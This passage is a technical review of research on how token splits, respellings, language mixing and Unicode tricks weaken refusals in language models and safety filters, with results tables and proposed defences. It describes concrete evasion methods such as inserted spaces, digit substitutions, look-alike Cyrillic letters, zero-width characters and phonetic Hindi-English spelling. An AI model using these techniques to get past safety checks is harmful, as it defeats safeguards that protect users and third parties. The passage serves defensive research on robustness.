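When requests were split differently, the number that Llama Guard missed on AdvBench rose from 17 to 84 out of 520. The Masterkey results involve few requests, with Llama Guard's misses rising from 15 to 25 and ShieldGemma's from 36 to 39. ShieldGemma's main problem was that it missed more than half of the harmful requests even in their canonical form. In a separate check on 100 harmful questions, it rated them 21% likely to be unsafe on average, compared with Llama Guard's 91%. With chosen splits, the averages fell to 14% and 84%.

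The search targeted the chat models, so splits chosen to mislead the filters might have been more effective at doing so. But the result assumes that the filter receives the caller's tokens. If it receives text instead, it tokenises the prompt itself, so only the table's canonical rows apply.

### Why might refusals be more fragile than understanding?

Geh and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of training. Pretraining teaches the model to understand a string under many of its possible splits. Safety training is much smaller, so the refusals it teaches may stay tied to the canonical split. Some splits would then be close enough to canonical for the model to understand the request but too far away to trigger the refusal. They conclude that a full solution might require building safety into pretraining.

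This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have varied the amount of safety training, or added non-canonical splits to it, and measured refusals again. Small scale also can't be the only reason that refusals carry over less well. Supervised fine-tuning is small compared with pretraining and normally uses canonical splits too, yet the results from Zheng and colleagues show that the fluent answering it teaches carries over to other splits. Perhaps a model has to recognise a few particular words to refuse, but needs only the gist to reply fluently.

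The closest study to the missing experiment measures accuracy instead of refusals. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on word puzzles, such as finding letters inside words. After ordinary fine-tuning, random splits reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. When the fine-tuning data contained enough random splits, accuracy stayed almost constant however finely the test questions were split. Training on evenly sampled splits also helped when a search picked the worst split for each question. The model's pretraining was ordinary, so these results give some reason to hope that safety training on varied splits would be enough, without changes to pretraining.

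A similar attempt on science questions worked less well. The multilingual study fine-tuned Qwen 3 on English questions, with up to 30 differently split copies of each. In the best version, accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random ones. The model was still as sensitive to the split, with a relative drop between the two of 8.6%, compared with 8.5% before. Varied splits may have helped more on word puzzles because those depend directly on the letters inside tokens. It isn't clear which of the two tasks refusal resembles.

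### Turning tokens back into text

A simpler defence is for the service to turn incoming tokens back into text and tokenise that text again. Given [peng, uin], it would recover "penguin" and produce [p, enguin], as if the user had typed the word. Geh and colleagues suggest this remedy but report no measurements of it. Retokenising produces the canonical split by definition, so the scores should return to those in the canonical rows of the tables. They wouldn't fall to zero, because the models answered some harmful requests even in canonical form.

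Geh and colleagues say that the remedy solves the problem completely only if it loses no information, and that duplicate tokens are an obstacle to this. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both stand for the letter q. Geh and colleagues count 8,381 such conflicting pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

Duplicates do lose information, but they don't defeat the remedy. Whichever of the two numbers a caller sends, decoding gives q, and the tokeniser then produces the same number for q every time. For any two token sequences u and v and a tokeniser T:

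if decode(u) = decode(v), then T(decode(u)) = T(decode(v))

This holds even when several tokens share a string. The service can't recover which token ID the caller sent, but that doesn't matter because the defence is meant to remove the caller's choice. If every string had only one possible token sequence, there would be no non-canonical splits to defend against.

The lost information matters mainly to callers with a good reason to choose their own tokens, such as a researcher who wants to group digits from the right. Decoding can also damage unusual input, because a byte-level token that holds only part of a character typically decodes to a generic replacement symbol if the other part is missing. This may explain the high counts for OLMo 2 and Llama 3, since fewer than 800 tokens that decode to the same symbol are enough to make 309,862 pairs. If a caller sent such partial characters, decoding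 would alter the text, but the model would still receive a canonical split of the altered text.

If a service decodes and re-tokenises a whole prompt, including the chat template, an end-of-turn token may become several ordinary tokens. A tokeniser function that recognises the written forms of special tokens avoids this, but a user could then spell one out in ordinary tokens and have the service convert it into a real one. It is safer to decode and re-tokenise only the user's message, with that recognition switched off, and to add the template afterwards.

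None of this restrains people who run an open-weight model themselves, because they can leave the step out.

### Text-only services and the model's own tokens

Users of a service that accepts only text can't choose how their text is split, so they can't submit the token sequences that Geh and colleagues found. Their search also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release. The jailbreak scores therefore apply to models that people run themselves, and possibly to services that accept token IDs without re-tokenising them.

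Non-canonical tokens can still enter a conversation through the model's replies. A model writes one token at a time, and the usual procedure doesn't force the result to match the tokens the tokeniser would have produced for the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities gives every token sequence a probability above zero, though usually a small one for non-canonical sequences.

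Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) found in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* that a model can split identical output text in different ways. They asked Qwen 2.5 to translate a sentence about a Brazilian river into German and received the same translation once in 26 tokens and once in 28, because the model had split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. Since companies charge by the token, the 28-token version would cost 7.7% more.

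Chatzi and colleagues then sent each of their prompts 100 times to open-weight models and to hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Hosted services often hide the tokens but disclose how many there are, so if a pair of identical replies has different token counts, at least one is non-canonical. In German, every model produced such pairs except Google's, which still gave a few non-canonical replies (under 1%). The problem was more common in less widely used languages. In Turkish and Swahili, at least 7% of prompts led one OpenAI model to produce such pairs.

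When writing English, models seem to rarely depart from the canonical split, which is the one their tokeniser would produce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, measured an unmodified Llama 3.1 on three English benchmarks and found that its replies had on average the same number of tokens as their canonical versions, to two decimal places. Fine-tuning can change this preference: four models trained on finely split replies used about two to two and a half times as many tokens for the same text, with only a small loss of accuracy.

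Non-canonical tokens in a model's output could affect safety because the model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes. In a translation task, Chatzi and colleagues found that once an OpenAI model had split a word non-canonically, it usually split later occurrences the same way. A long reply could therefore give the model a partly non-canonical context even though the user sent only text. None of these studies measured whether such a context weakens refusals. The effect may well be small, because the model's own splits are mostly canonical and nobody has selected them to cause harm.

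A service could re-tokenise earlier replies before each new turn, but that wouldn't help within a single reply. Chatzi and colleagues propose a method that would, by restricting the model at each step to tokens that keep its output canonical. In their tests, this made little difference to the quality of the replies or the time taken to produce them.

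## Why can unusual spelling weaken a refusal?

A user of a text-only service can change the tokens the model receives by typing "pengu1n" instead of "penguin", and people will still recognise the word. She can do this without controlling how the service splits text, so unusual spelling can weaken refusals in hosted models as well as in models that people run themselves.

Two recent studies show that respelling words can weaken refusals. They attribute this to the tokeniser splitting familiar words into pieces that safety training never covered. However, their experiments don't separate the effect of the broken tokens from that of the odd spelling itself.

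### One changed letter

In GPT-4o's tokeniser, " great" is a single token, number 2212. If a user types "gre4t", the pre-splitter separates the digit from the letters, so the word becomes at least three tokens: " gre", "4" and "t". Adding a space, as in "gr eat", splits the word into the chunks " gr" and " eat", and the second is a different English word. Both changes remove token 2212 from the model's input.

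### The proposed chain of causes

In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) propose that a changed character breaks a word that indicates danger into unfamiliar pieces. The model still interprets the request correctly because its pretraining text contained much messy writing. But its safety training used clean text, so when it processes these pieces, its late layers (the last stages of its computation) produce too weak a signal to trigger a refusal.

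They tested this on five open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. Li and colleagues compared the scores of typical first words of a refusal, such as "Sorry", with those of typical first words of a compliant reply, such as "Sure":

gap = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word

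A positive gap means the reply will probably open with a refusal. The experiment used 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a published test set, with spaces added inside words in places chosen to lower the gap. The table shows how often the gap turned negative and how an automatic judge rated the replies that followed.

| Model | Requests with a positive gap | Flipped to negative | Flips judged fully harmful | Flips judged partly harmful |
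|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 92% | 26% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 80% | 26% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41 | 100% | 12% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 49 | 86% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49 | 84% | not judged | not judged |

The flip rates of 80% to 100% are high partly because the spaces were meant to cause flips, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A flip also concerns only the first word of the reply. Across the four judged models, 48% of flips led to harmful answers (18% fully harmful and 30% partly harmful). In the other 52%, the model opened as if to comply but gave nothing harmful. The judge read only the first 300 characters of each reply, so it could have missed a later change of direction.

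The gap predicts refusals well in some models and poorly in others. When a refused request was paired with an answered one, the refused request had the larger gap in 98% of pairs for Llama 3.1 but only 66% for Qwen 2.5. Random guessing would pick the refused request in 50% of pairs.

Changing the tokens isn't enough by itself to weaken a refusal. Li and colleagues replaced single characters more than 520,000 times across four models. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% moved the gap by more than one point, and those were mostly in words that made the request sound dangerous. In another test, they altered one word of each request, with up to 200 attempts. Llama 3.1 gave at least one reply without refusal phrases for 41% of requests when the altered word was safety-relevant, compared with 13% when it was neutral. When a judge checked the replies for actual harm, altering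 safety-relevant words was more effective in only four of the six models tested.

### Activation patching

Li and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the damage occurs. Activations are the vectors that each layer passes to the next. The experimenter saves the model's activations on the normal request, then runs the model on the respelt request and replaces the activations at one layer with the saved ones. If the gap recovers, that layer's activations carried information that the respelling had damaged.

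restoration = (patched gap − respelt gap) / (normal gap − respelt gap)

For example, if the normal gap is 20, the respelt gap is −5 and the patched gap is 5, the patch restores 10 of the 25 lost points, or 40%.

In a separate calculation that added up each layer's direct contribution to the gap, the push towards refusal came mostly from about the last 30% of layers. The patching results point to earlier layers. Li and colleagues measured how much more a patch at each layer restored than a patch one layer earlier. The largest increase was at layer 19 of 36 in Qwen 3, 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 and 9 of 32 in Mistral. It was at the very end only in Gemma.

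With 20 requests per model and margins of error of 16 to 21 points, the exact layers are uncertain. But the results suggest that much of the damage happens in the middle of the network, and that the late layers produce a weaker refusal because of the input they receive.

### What the safety data contain

Companies rarely publish their safety data, so Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) for digits in place of letters, spaces inside words and erratic capitals. They found no deliberately disguised prompts. When they tested the scanner on prompts they had disguised themselves, it caught all of those with digits, 99% of those with erratic capitals and all of those with ten added spaces, but only 53% of those with six. Their published example of a flipped refusal has eight added spaces, so the scan may have missed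 similar prompts.

The scan also does not detect plain typos. "Pengiun" would pass all three checks, and typed messages usually contain some mistakes like it. Publicly available safety data may therefore lack deliberate disguises but still contain many words that are split into several tokens. Even correctly spelt words can be split this way, as "penguin" is in Llama 3.

The evidence that models understand the pieces is mixed. When Li and colleagues asked the five models what 20 broken words referred to, the models identified 30% to 60% of them. The role of later training is better established. On normally spelt harmful requests, three of the models had average gaps of 1.6 to 2.6 before instruction and safety training and 9.0 to 15.7 afterwards, so this training creates most of the refusal signal.

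### Attempted repairs

If missing data is the cause, adding that data should help. Li and colleagues trained 55 checkpoints (saved versions of the models) using two methods, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The supervised fine-tuning used refusals as the example replies. Preference training shows a model a better and a worse reply to the same request and makes the better one more likely.

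In the versions below, half of the harmful training requests had unusual spellings. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 200 harmful requests for which at least one of up to 200 respellings got a fully or partly harmful answer. The false refusal rate is the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, preference training | ASR, fine-tuning | False refusals before | False refusals, preference training | False refusals, fine-tuning |
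|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |

Small differences in the ASR columns mean little, because the rates depend heavily on the judge. Three automatic judges rated the same 50 replies from a preference-trained Llama and put its ASR at 24%, 32% and 42%. Li and colleagues measured this disagreement only on versions of Llama. They describe the ranking of those versions as stable, but a majority vote of the judges gave the preference-trained Llama a higher ASR than the original, at 36% against 32%.

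Preference training did not consistently fix the problem. Its best result was on Mistral, but when Li and colleagues repeated that training with fewer examples and four different random seeds, the attack success rates were 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%, compared with 35% for the model without preference training.

They count fine-tuning as a success on three of the five families: Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The ASR supports this for Llama and Gemma, but Mistral's fell by only 4.5 points. Mistral did become more resistant to added spaces, which flipped 22% of its refusals of harmful requests after training, down from 94%. Flips of its mistaken refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 96% to 4%. The training seems to have made Mistral more inclined to refuse in general, without teaching it to recognise harmful words split into pieces.

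A comparison on Llama supports this reading. Fine-tuning only on normally spelt requests raised false refusals to 67.6%, almost exactly as much as fine-tuning that included unusual spellings, and made refusals nearly as resistant to added spaces, so the misspelt examples added little. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) offers a possible reason for the false refusals. It reports that stock refusal phrases and their association with particular keywords in the training data both affect how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Li and colleagues trained on refusals in five set styles, which may have strengthened such associations.

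These results don't rule out a better training method, since Li and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights in each model. Two measures did better without changing the weights. Screening prompts with the safety filter Llama Guard 3 cut the attack success rate to 10% on Llama and 7% on Mistral, while false refusals rose by less than one percentage point. Letting Qwen 3 reason in writing before it answered cut harmful answers from 5.5% to 1.5%, and the model often wrote out the intended word in its reasoning before refusing. Instructing the models to analyse the request first raised Mistral's refusals from 36% to 62% but didn't help Llama.

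### Phonetic spelling in mixed Hindi and English

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, studied misspellings that preserve a word's sound, such as "dezain" for "design". People write like this in text messages, often while mixing languages. Aswal and Jaiswal wrote 460 harmful requests in three versions: English, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters, and the same mixture with key words misspelt. The table gives the average attack success rates without added jailbreak text.

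| Model | English | Mixed | Mixed and misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% |

The effect also occurs in GPT-4o mini, a hosted model, so it isn't confined to models that people run themselves. The model could still interpret the misspelt requests, since 99% of its replies that weren't refusals were relevant to the question. OpenAI's moderation service, a safety filter, flagged about 61% of the English requests but only 7% of the mixed and misspelt ones.

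Aswal and Jaiswal call tokenisation the "root cause". Their main evidence is an attribution analysis of Llama 3, which estimates how much each input token contributed to a refusal. Sensitive words contributed strongly when spelt normally but contributed little when respelt and split into pieces. They analysed prompts where the misspelt version usually succeeded and the mixed version usually failed, so the analysis can't show how common this pattern is.

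### Is the tokeniser the root cause?

The misspelt prompts differ from the English ones in more than their tokens. In the worked example for the attribution analysis, "purpose" became "uddeshy" and "specific" became "vishisht", which are both Hindi words. One of the two sensitive words was also translated into Hindi rather than misspelt. The spelling, language and tokens all changed together, so the analysis can't separate their effects.

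Mixing languages can greatly weaken refusals even without deliberate misspelling. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) mixed English with each of ten other languages in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. On their general test set, the average attack success rate rose from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 and from 18% to 72% for Mistral. In their examples, key words also contributed less to the reply after mixing, so this pattern doesn't require misspelling.

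Models may refuse less often when Hindi is mixed into a prompt because their safety training is weak in languages other than English. That would lower refusals even if every Hindi word were a single token. Tokenisation could also contribute, because Hindi written in Latin letters can split into many tokens, as with the translated word in the worked example, which became five.

In Aswal and Jaiswal's tests, mixing languages raised Llama's ASR by 28 points, and misspelling words in the mixed prompts raised it by another 28. The same misspellings lowered the ASR for Gemma and Mistral, although they should have raised it if broken words were all that mattered. The likely reason is that these two models understood the misspelt prompts less well, since the share of relevant replies fell from 89% to 65% for Gemma and from 94% to 74% for Mistral.

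Li and colleagues worked only in English, which rules out language mixing as an explanation for their results but not rare spelling. The TokSuite experiment gives some support to the rare-spelling explanation. Its byte-level ByT5 model lost about as much accuracy on altered text as most of the other models, even though a typo can't break a word into smaller pieces for that model. However, Li and colleagues found that unusual Unicode characters that left the key words whole moved Qwen 3's gap less than half as much as added spaces did. This favours the tokeniser explanation, although those characters may also have disturbed the spelling less.

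A refusal can weaken even when the spelling is normal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced a single word in harmful prompts with an ordinary synonym. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 points across eight open-weight models, while the replies became only slightly more harmful. Respelling a word may therefore work partly by removing a word that the model associates with refusal, whatever tokens replace it. In the one model whose internals they examined closely, late layers produced most of the shift towards refusal that harm-related words caused. Those words were spelt normally, so a late refusal signal is not a sign of broken tokens.

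Aswal and Jaiswal's repair also gives some reason to doubt their claim. They retrained the upper layers of Llama 3 so that its output for a mixed-language, misspelt prompt matched its output for the English version. On a separate set of 521 automatically generated prompts, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 19%, or to 22% in a variant that also aligned the internal activations. The tokeniser didn't change, so the model still received the same broken words, yet it refused far more often. This suggests that the problem lies at least as much in what the model learned to do with the pieces as in how the tokeniser splits the words. But the training pairs combined language mixing and misspelling, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Aswal and Jaiswal also didn't report whether the repaired model refused more harmless requests.

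I would describe tokenisation as a probable contributing cause.

 
Neither study shows that it is the root cause.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could separate the effect of broken tokens from that of odd spelling by using an open-weight model that accepts token numbers as input. In the table, "great" stands for the key word of a request.

| Version | Text | Tokens |
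|---|---|---|
| A | great | great |
| B | great | gre, a, t |
| C | gre4t | gre, 4, t |

The difference between A and B measures the effect of splitting the word, because the text is identical. The difference between B and C measures the effect of the odd spelling, because the word is split in the same places. Splitting and respelling a neutral word in each request would show whether the effect depends on the key word, and asking the model to repeat the key word would show whether it could still identify it. Repeating the test in English and in mixed-language sentences would show how much mixing languages adds to the effect.

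Geh and colleagues found that changing how a request is split into tokens, without changing its spelling, can weaken refusals in small models. However, they chose splits of the whole request for their effect and didn't test matching misspellings, so their results can't show how much splitting contributes when someone misspells a word.

The missing test case is an unusual spelling that doesn't split a word into more tokens. Existing models rarely have a single token for a rare misspelling, so testing this case requires specially trained models. A researcher could give the same safety training to two models that differ only in their tokenisers, one of which works byte by byte. In the byte-level model, changing "great" to "gre4t" changes one of five tokens but not the number of tokens. The researcher could also vary how much of the safety training is in Hindi to test the role of multilingual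 safety training.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used a similar crossed design to separate the effects of harmful content and alarming words, with 120 prompts for each of the four combinations. Harmful content multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 170, and alarming words by about 9. Because the prompts came from different datasets, they also differed in other ways. Respelling the same requests would avoid this problem.

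The result would affect which fix developers should choose. If B weakened refusals almost as much as C, safety training on varied splits of ordinary text might be enough. If only C weakened them, developers would need to include misspellings in safety training, and changing the tokeniser would probably not help much.

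## What do Unicode and whitespace normalisation change, and what do they leave alone?

Some altered spellings never reach the model, because the normaliser undoes them first. If a user types "ｇｒｅａｔ" in full-width letters, which match the width of Chinese and Japanese characters, T5's normaliser turns the word into plain "great". Llama 3's tokeniser receives the full-width letters as typed. If the user swaps the Latin a for the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, the altered word reaches both models, because none of Unicode's standard normalisation forms changes that letter.

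### Two kinds of equivalence

Unicode often has more than one way to write the same character. The letter é can be a single code point (233) or an ordinary e (101) followed by a combining accent (769). The two versions look identical, but "café" takes five bytes with the first and six with the second. A byte-level tokeniser with no normaliser therefore gives them different tokens.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines such versions as canonically equivalent, meaning that they represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. Canonical equivalence also covers a few symbols that Unicode includes twice. For example, the sign for the ångström, a unit of length, has a different code point from the Swedish letter Å but is canonically equivalent to it.

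Compatibility equivalence is a weaker relation between characters that share an underlying identity but may look or behave differently, such as ² and 2, ① and 1, or the joined letters ﬁ and the separate letters f and i. The no-break space, which prevents a line from breaking there, is compatibility equivalent to an ordinary space.

The four standard Unicode normalisation forms differ in whether they replace only canonical equivalents or compatibility equivalents as well, and in whether they leave letters and accents separate or recombine them.

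| | Letters and accents separate | Letters and accents recombined |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical equivalents only | NFD | NFC |
| Compatibility equivalents too | NFKD | NFKC |

Normalisation first breaks every character down as far as the chosen kind of equivalence allows, then sorts the accents on each letter into a fixed order. NFD and NFKD stop there, while NFC and NFKC then rejoin letters and accents wherever Unicode has a single code point for the combination.

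The sorting step matters when a letter has two accents. Suppose someone types ḋ, a d with a dot above, and then adds a combining dot below. The program separates the d from its dot and puts the dot below ahead of the dot above. NFC then joins the d to the dot below, producing ḍ followed by a combining dot above. The result looks the same as the original, but both code points have changed.

The table shows what each form does to some harmless examples, with code points in brackets.

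| Input | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point (233) | unchanged | e + accent (101, 769) | unchanged | e + accent (101, 769) |
| é as two code points (101, 769) | é (233) | unchanged | é (233) | unchanged |
| Ångström sign (8491) | Å (197) | A + ring (65, 778) | Å (197) | A + ring (65, 778) |
| Full-width ｅ (65349) | unchanged | unchanged | e (101) | e (101) |
| Superscript ² (178) | unchanged | unchanged | 2 (50) | 2 (50) |
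| No-break space (160) | unchanged | unchanged | space (32) | space (32) |
| Cyrillic а (1072) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space (8203) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

NFC makes little difference to most text. The World Wide Web Consortium recommends it for all web content, and the Unicode Consortium notes that much text is already in NFC. Training data taken from web pages therefore probably contains the one-code-point é far more often than the two-code-point version.

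When several programs normalise a prompt in turn, the final text is compatibility-normalised if any of them uses a compatibility form. For example, if a researcher's script applies NFKC and the tokeniser then applies NFC, the result is the same as NFKC alone, because NFC can't restore a superscript that NFKC has already replaced with an ordinary character.

Normalising the parts of a prompt separately doesn't guarantee that the whole is normalised. If the instruction wrapper ends in "a" and the request begins with a combining circumflex, both parts are already in NFC, but the joined text is not, because NFC would merge the two characters into "â". A script that builds prompts from parts should therefore normalise the finished text. The Unicode version rarely matters, since the Consortium guarantees that later versions will normalise existing characters in the same way. But an old program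 can't normalise characters Unicode has added since.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

None of the four Unicode normalisation forms merges the Latin a with the Cyrillic а, because equivalence depends on which character a code point represents, not on its shape. Merging them would also damage ordinary text. Replacing the two Cyrillic а's in the Russian word мама ("mum") with Latin ones would leave a word in two alphabets.

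The Consortium handles look-alikes separately, with a method for detecting them that it describes in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2021). A program converts a string to NFD, replaces each character with a standard representative of its shape, and applies NFD again. The result is the string's skeleton:

X and Y are confusable if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

By this test, "paypal" in Latin letters matches a version with Cyrillic а's, so a website could reject the second as a misleading username.

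Skeletons are useful for comparing strings but make poor input for a language model. According to the standard, they are not intended for display, storage or transmission. For example, the mathematical bold capital I looks like a lowercase L in most fonts, so the look-alike table maps it to l. NFKC turns the same character into a plain capital I, which is what the writer meant. The developer paultendo counts 31 such conflicts in the blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A program that applied the look-alike table to a prompt could therefore introduce spelling mistakes.

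Invisible characters are harder to notice when checking a prompt by eye. If someone puts a zero-width space between "gr" and "eat", the screen still shows "great". But Llama 3's pre-splitter splits the word there and attaches the invisible character to "eat", so the tokens change much as they would with an ordinary space.

Word-counting programs have similar problems. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) gave three text-analysis tools a short sentence containing an emoji and look-alike letters. He argues that a person would count eight words, but one tool counted nine and the other two counted thirteen.

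Developers can add their own rules for such characters. *Use custom normalization rule*, part of the documentation for Google's SentencePiece tokeniser library, explains that a rule can replace any sequence of characters with another, or with nothing. A tokeniser can therefore delete zero-width spaces even though no standard form does. A tokeniser labelled "NFKC" in its settings may have extra rules like this. It may also apply only part of NFKC, since SentencePiece leaves out some character sequences that full NFKC would normalise.

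### How tokenisers treat spaces

SentencePiece replaces each space with the visible symbol ▁, so that the space can become part of a token. By default, it also adds a ▁ at the start of the text. According to a comment in Android's copy of the code, this makes it easier for the tokeniser to learn "world" as a single token, because the word then appears as "▁world" both at the start of a text and in "hello world".

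Another default setting reduces repeated spaces to one and removes spaces from both ends of the text. Android's tests confirm that SentencePiece's clean-up also turns a tab into a space. Llama 3's tokeniser does none of this. The table shows how the two approaches treat "hello there" typed in slightly different ways. The middle column gives the text after SentencePiece's clean-up, and the last gives the chunks that Llama 3's pre-splitting rule produces.

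| Typed text | SentencePiece, default settings | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| hello there | ▁hello▁there | "hello", " there" |
| with two spaces between the words | ▁hello▁there | "hello", " ", " there" |
| with a space at the start | ▁hello▁there | " hello", " there" |
| with a space at the end | ▁hello▁there | "hello", " there", " " |
| with a tab between the words | ▁hello▁there | "hello", then the tab and "there" |

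A model that uses SentencePiece's default settings receives the same input all five times, whereas Llama 3 receives five different inputs. The code that applies the chat template can reduce that number by stripping spaces from both ends of a message, as one published implementation for Llama 3 does. The versions with a space at the start or end then become identical to the plain one.

A missing space can change the tokens more than an extra space. GPT-4o's token for " great" begins with the space. A second space before "great" in "tiktoken is great!" adds one token and leaves the original six in place, but deleting the only space removes the " great" token. A prompt that opens with "great" doesn't use that token either, so a study that compares a word on its own with the same word in a sentence may be comparing different tokens.

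### Settings in six tokenisers

The table compares the public tokeniser files of six models. Multilingual BERT here means the version that keeps capital letters.

| Tokeniser | Unicode clean-up | é typed as two code points | x² | Two spaces in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | Stays as two | x² | Both kept |
| Qwen 2.5 | NFC | Becomes one | x² | Both kept |
| Gemma 2 | None | Stays as two | x² | Both kept, each as ▁ |
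| T5 | SentencePiece's version of NFKC | Becomes one | x2 | Reduced to one |
| Multilingual BERT | Deletes control characters and puts spaces around Chinese characters | Stays as two | x² | Only separate words |
| BERT, lower-case version | As above, and also removes capitals and accents | Becomes a plain e | x² | Only separate words |

The newer chat models in this table change less of the user's text than the older ones. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 apply no Unicode normalisation, and Qwen 2.5 applies only NFC, so none of the three converts full-width or decorative letters into plain ones. This fits the TokSuite results, in which only the model with XGLM's NFKC normaliser kept most of its accuracy on decorative text.

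Tokenisation differences can appear in ordinary use. Older Macs store accents in file names as separate code points, so a researcher who copies "café" from a file name may unknowingly send the "é" as two code points. Qwen 2.5 then receives the same tokens as if she had typed the word, but Llama 3 receives different ones.

The order of the rules can also matter. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* explains that its accent remover deletes only combining accents, so developers should apply NFD or NFKD first. Otherwise, "café" would keep its accent if the é is one code point but lose it if the é is two.

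Developers can change these settings in a later release, so a test report should give the exact version of the tokeniser. SentencePiece makes this easier by storing the normalisation rule in the same file as the vocabulary and applying it whenever someone uses that file. These settings don't show what a company's servers do to a prompt before it reaches the tokeniser.

### What stronger clean-up costs

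The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC or NFKD blindly to arbitrary text. It compares them to converting text to upper or lower case, which is useful for finding a word's core meaning but can remove distinctions that matter. The risk of losing those distinctions is a reason not to build NFKC into every tokeniser, even though it converts many disguised letters into plain ones.

NFKC can change the meaning of mathematical text. It turns x² into x2, which a model might still interpret correctly from context. But it also turns 3² into 32, which changes the value from 9 to 32. "1¼ cups of flour" becomes "11/4 cups", which looks like eleven quarters, more than twice as much flour. The model can't recover the original from the text it receives.

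Removing accents can merge different words. The French words pêche (fishing, or a peach) and péché (sin) both become "peche". Removing spaces can also lose information. Python programs use the spaces at the start of each line to show which lines belong together, so a model that writes Python needs a tokeniser that keeps them.

Deleting every invisible character would damage text in some languages. Persian letters normally join up, and writers use the zero-width non-joiner to keep two parts of a word apart without a visible gap. For example, می‌خواهم ("I want") has one after the second letter. A normaliser that deletes it runs the two parts together, and one that replaces it with a space splits the word in two. Google's original BERT code treats it as a control character and deletes it, so both BERT models in the table lose a distinction that careful Persian writers make.

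Many emoji depend on a related character, the zero-width joiner. Di Cristofaro shows that the face with spiral eyes consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a dizzy symbol. The emoji of two women kissing has eight code points, three of which are joiners, and takes 27 bytes in UTF-8. If a normaliser removed the joiners, the kissing emoji would split into a woman, a heart, a kiss mark and another woman.

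The Unicode Consortium's security standard permits the joiner and non-joiner in certain contexts in names such as usernames, though it restricts nearly all other characters that software may ignore. More advanced programs can also check whether a joiner changes how the word looks. A chatbot needs to accept a much wider range of text than a username field, so a blanket ban on these two characters would be harder to justify for a chatbot.

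### Do Unicode variants weaken refusals?

In an early study, *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, Daniel and Pal (2024) tested fifteen models with 38 sets of unusual characters, including mathematical letters, circled letters, upside-down text and Braille. They classified each of the 570 results as a jailbreak, a hallucination (a wrong or made-up answer) or a comprehension error. The table shows the counts for seven of the models.

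| Model | Jailbreaks | Hallucinations | Comprehension errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 28 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 25 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 2 | 1 |

The weaker models mostly misunderstood the prompts. When Daniel and Pal asked Mixtral "Can you understand me?" in a bold Gothic alphabet, it replied with a list of countries supposedly beginning with O. GPT-3.5 treated most of the styled prompts as requests for a Python program. These replies neither refuse nor comply with a request, so the fact that Mixtral was jailbroken only once doesn't show that its safety training was strong.

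The high counts for the stronger models are hard to interpret for a different reason. Every model's row adds up to 38, so the table has no category for prompts that a model understood and refused. A model that misunderstood fewer prompts therefore had to have a higher jailbreak count. Daniel and Pal report that models which understood the characters better were also easier to jailbreak, without claiming that one caused the other, but their counting method would produce this pattern regardless of the models' safety training.

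Daniel and Pal also used "jailbreak" in an unusual sense, and their counts cannot serve as attack success rates. They mostly tried to make models reveal their system prompts, but with GPT-4o they asked for false claims that the Earth is flat. They often began by getting the model to write in the unusual characters itself, so the styled text was only part of the method. They say the same prompts often failed in plain text, but their tables include no plain-text results. The jailbreaks also add up to 242 when counted by model but 222 when counted by character set, although both tables cover the same 570 tests.

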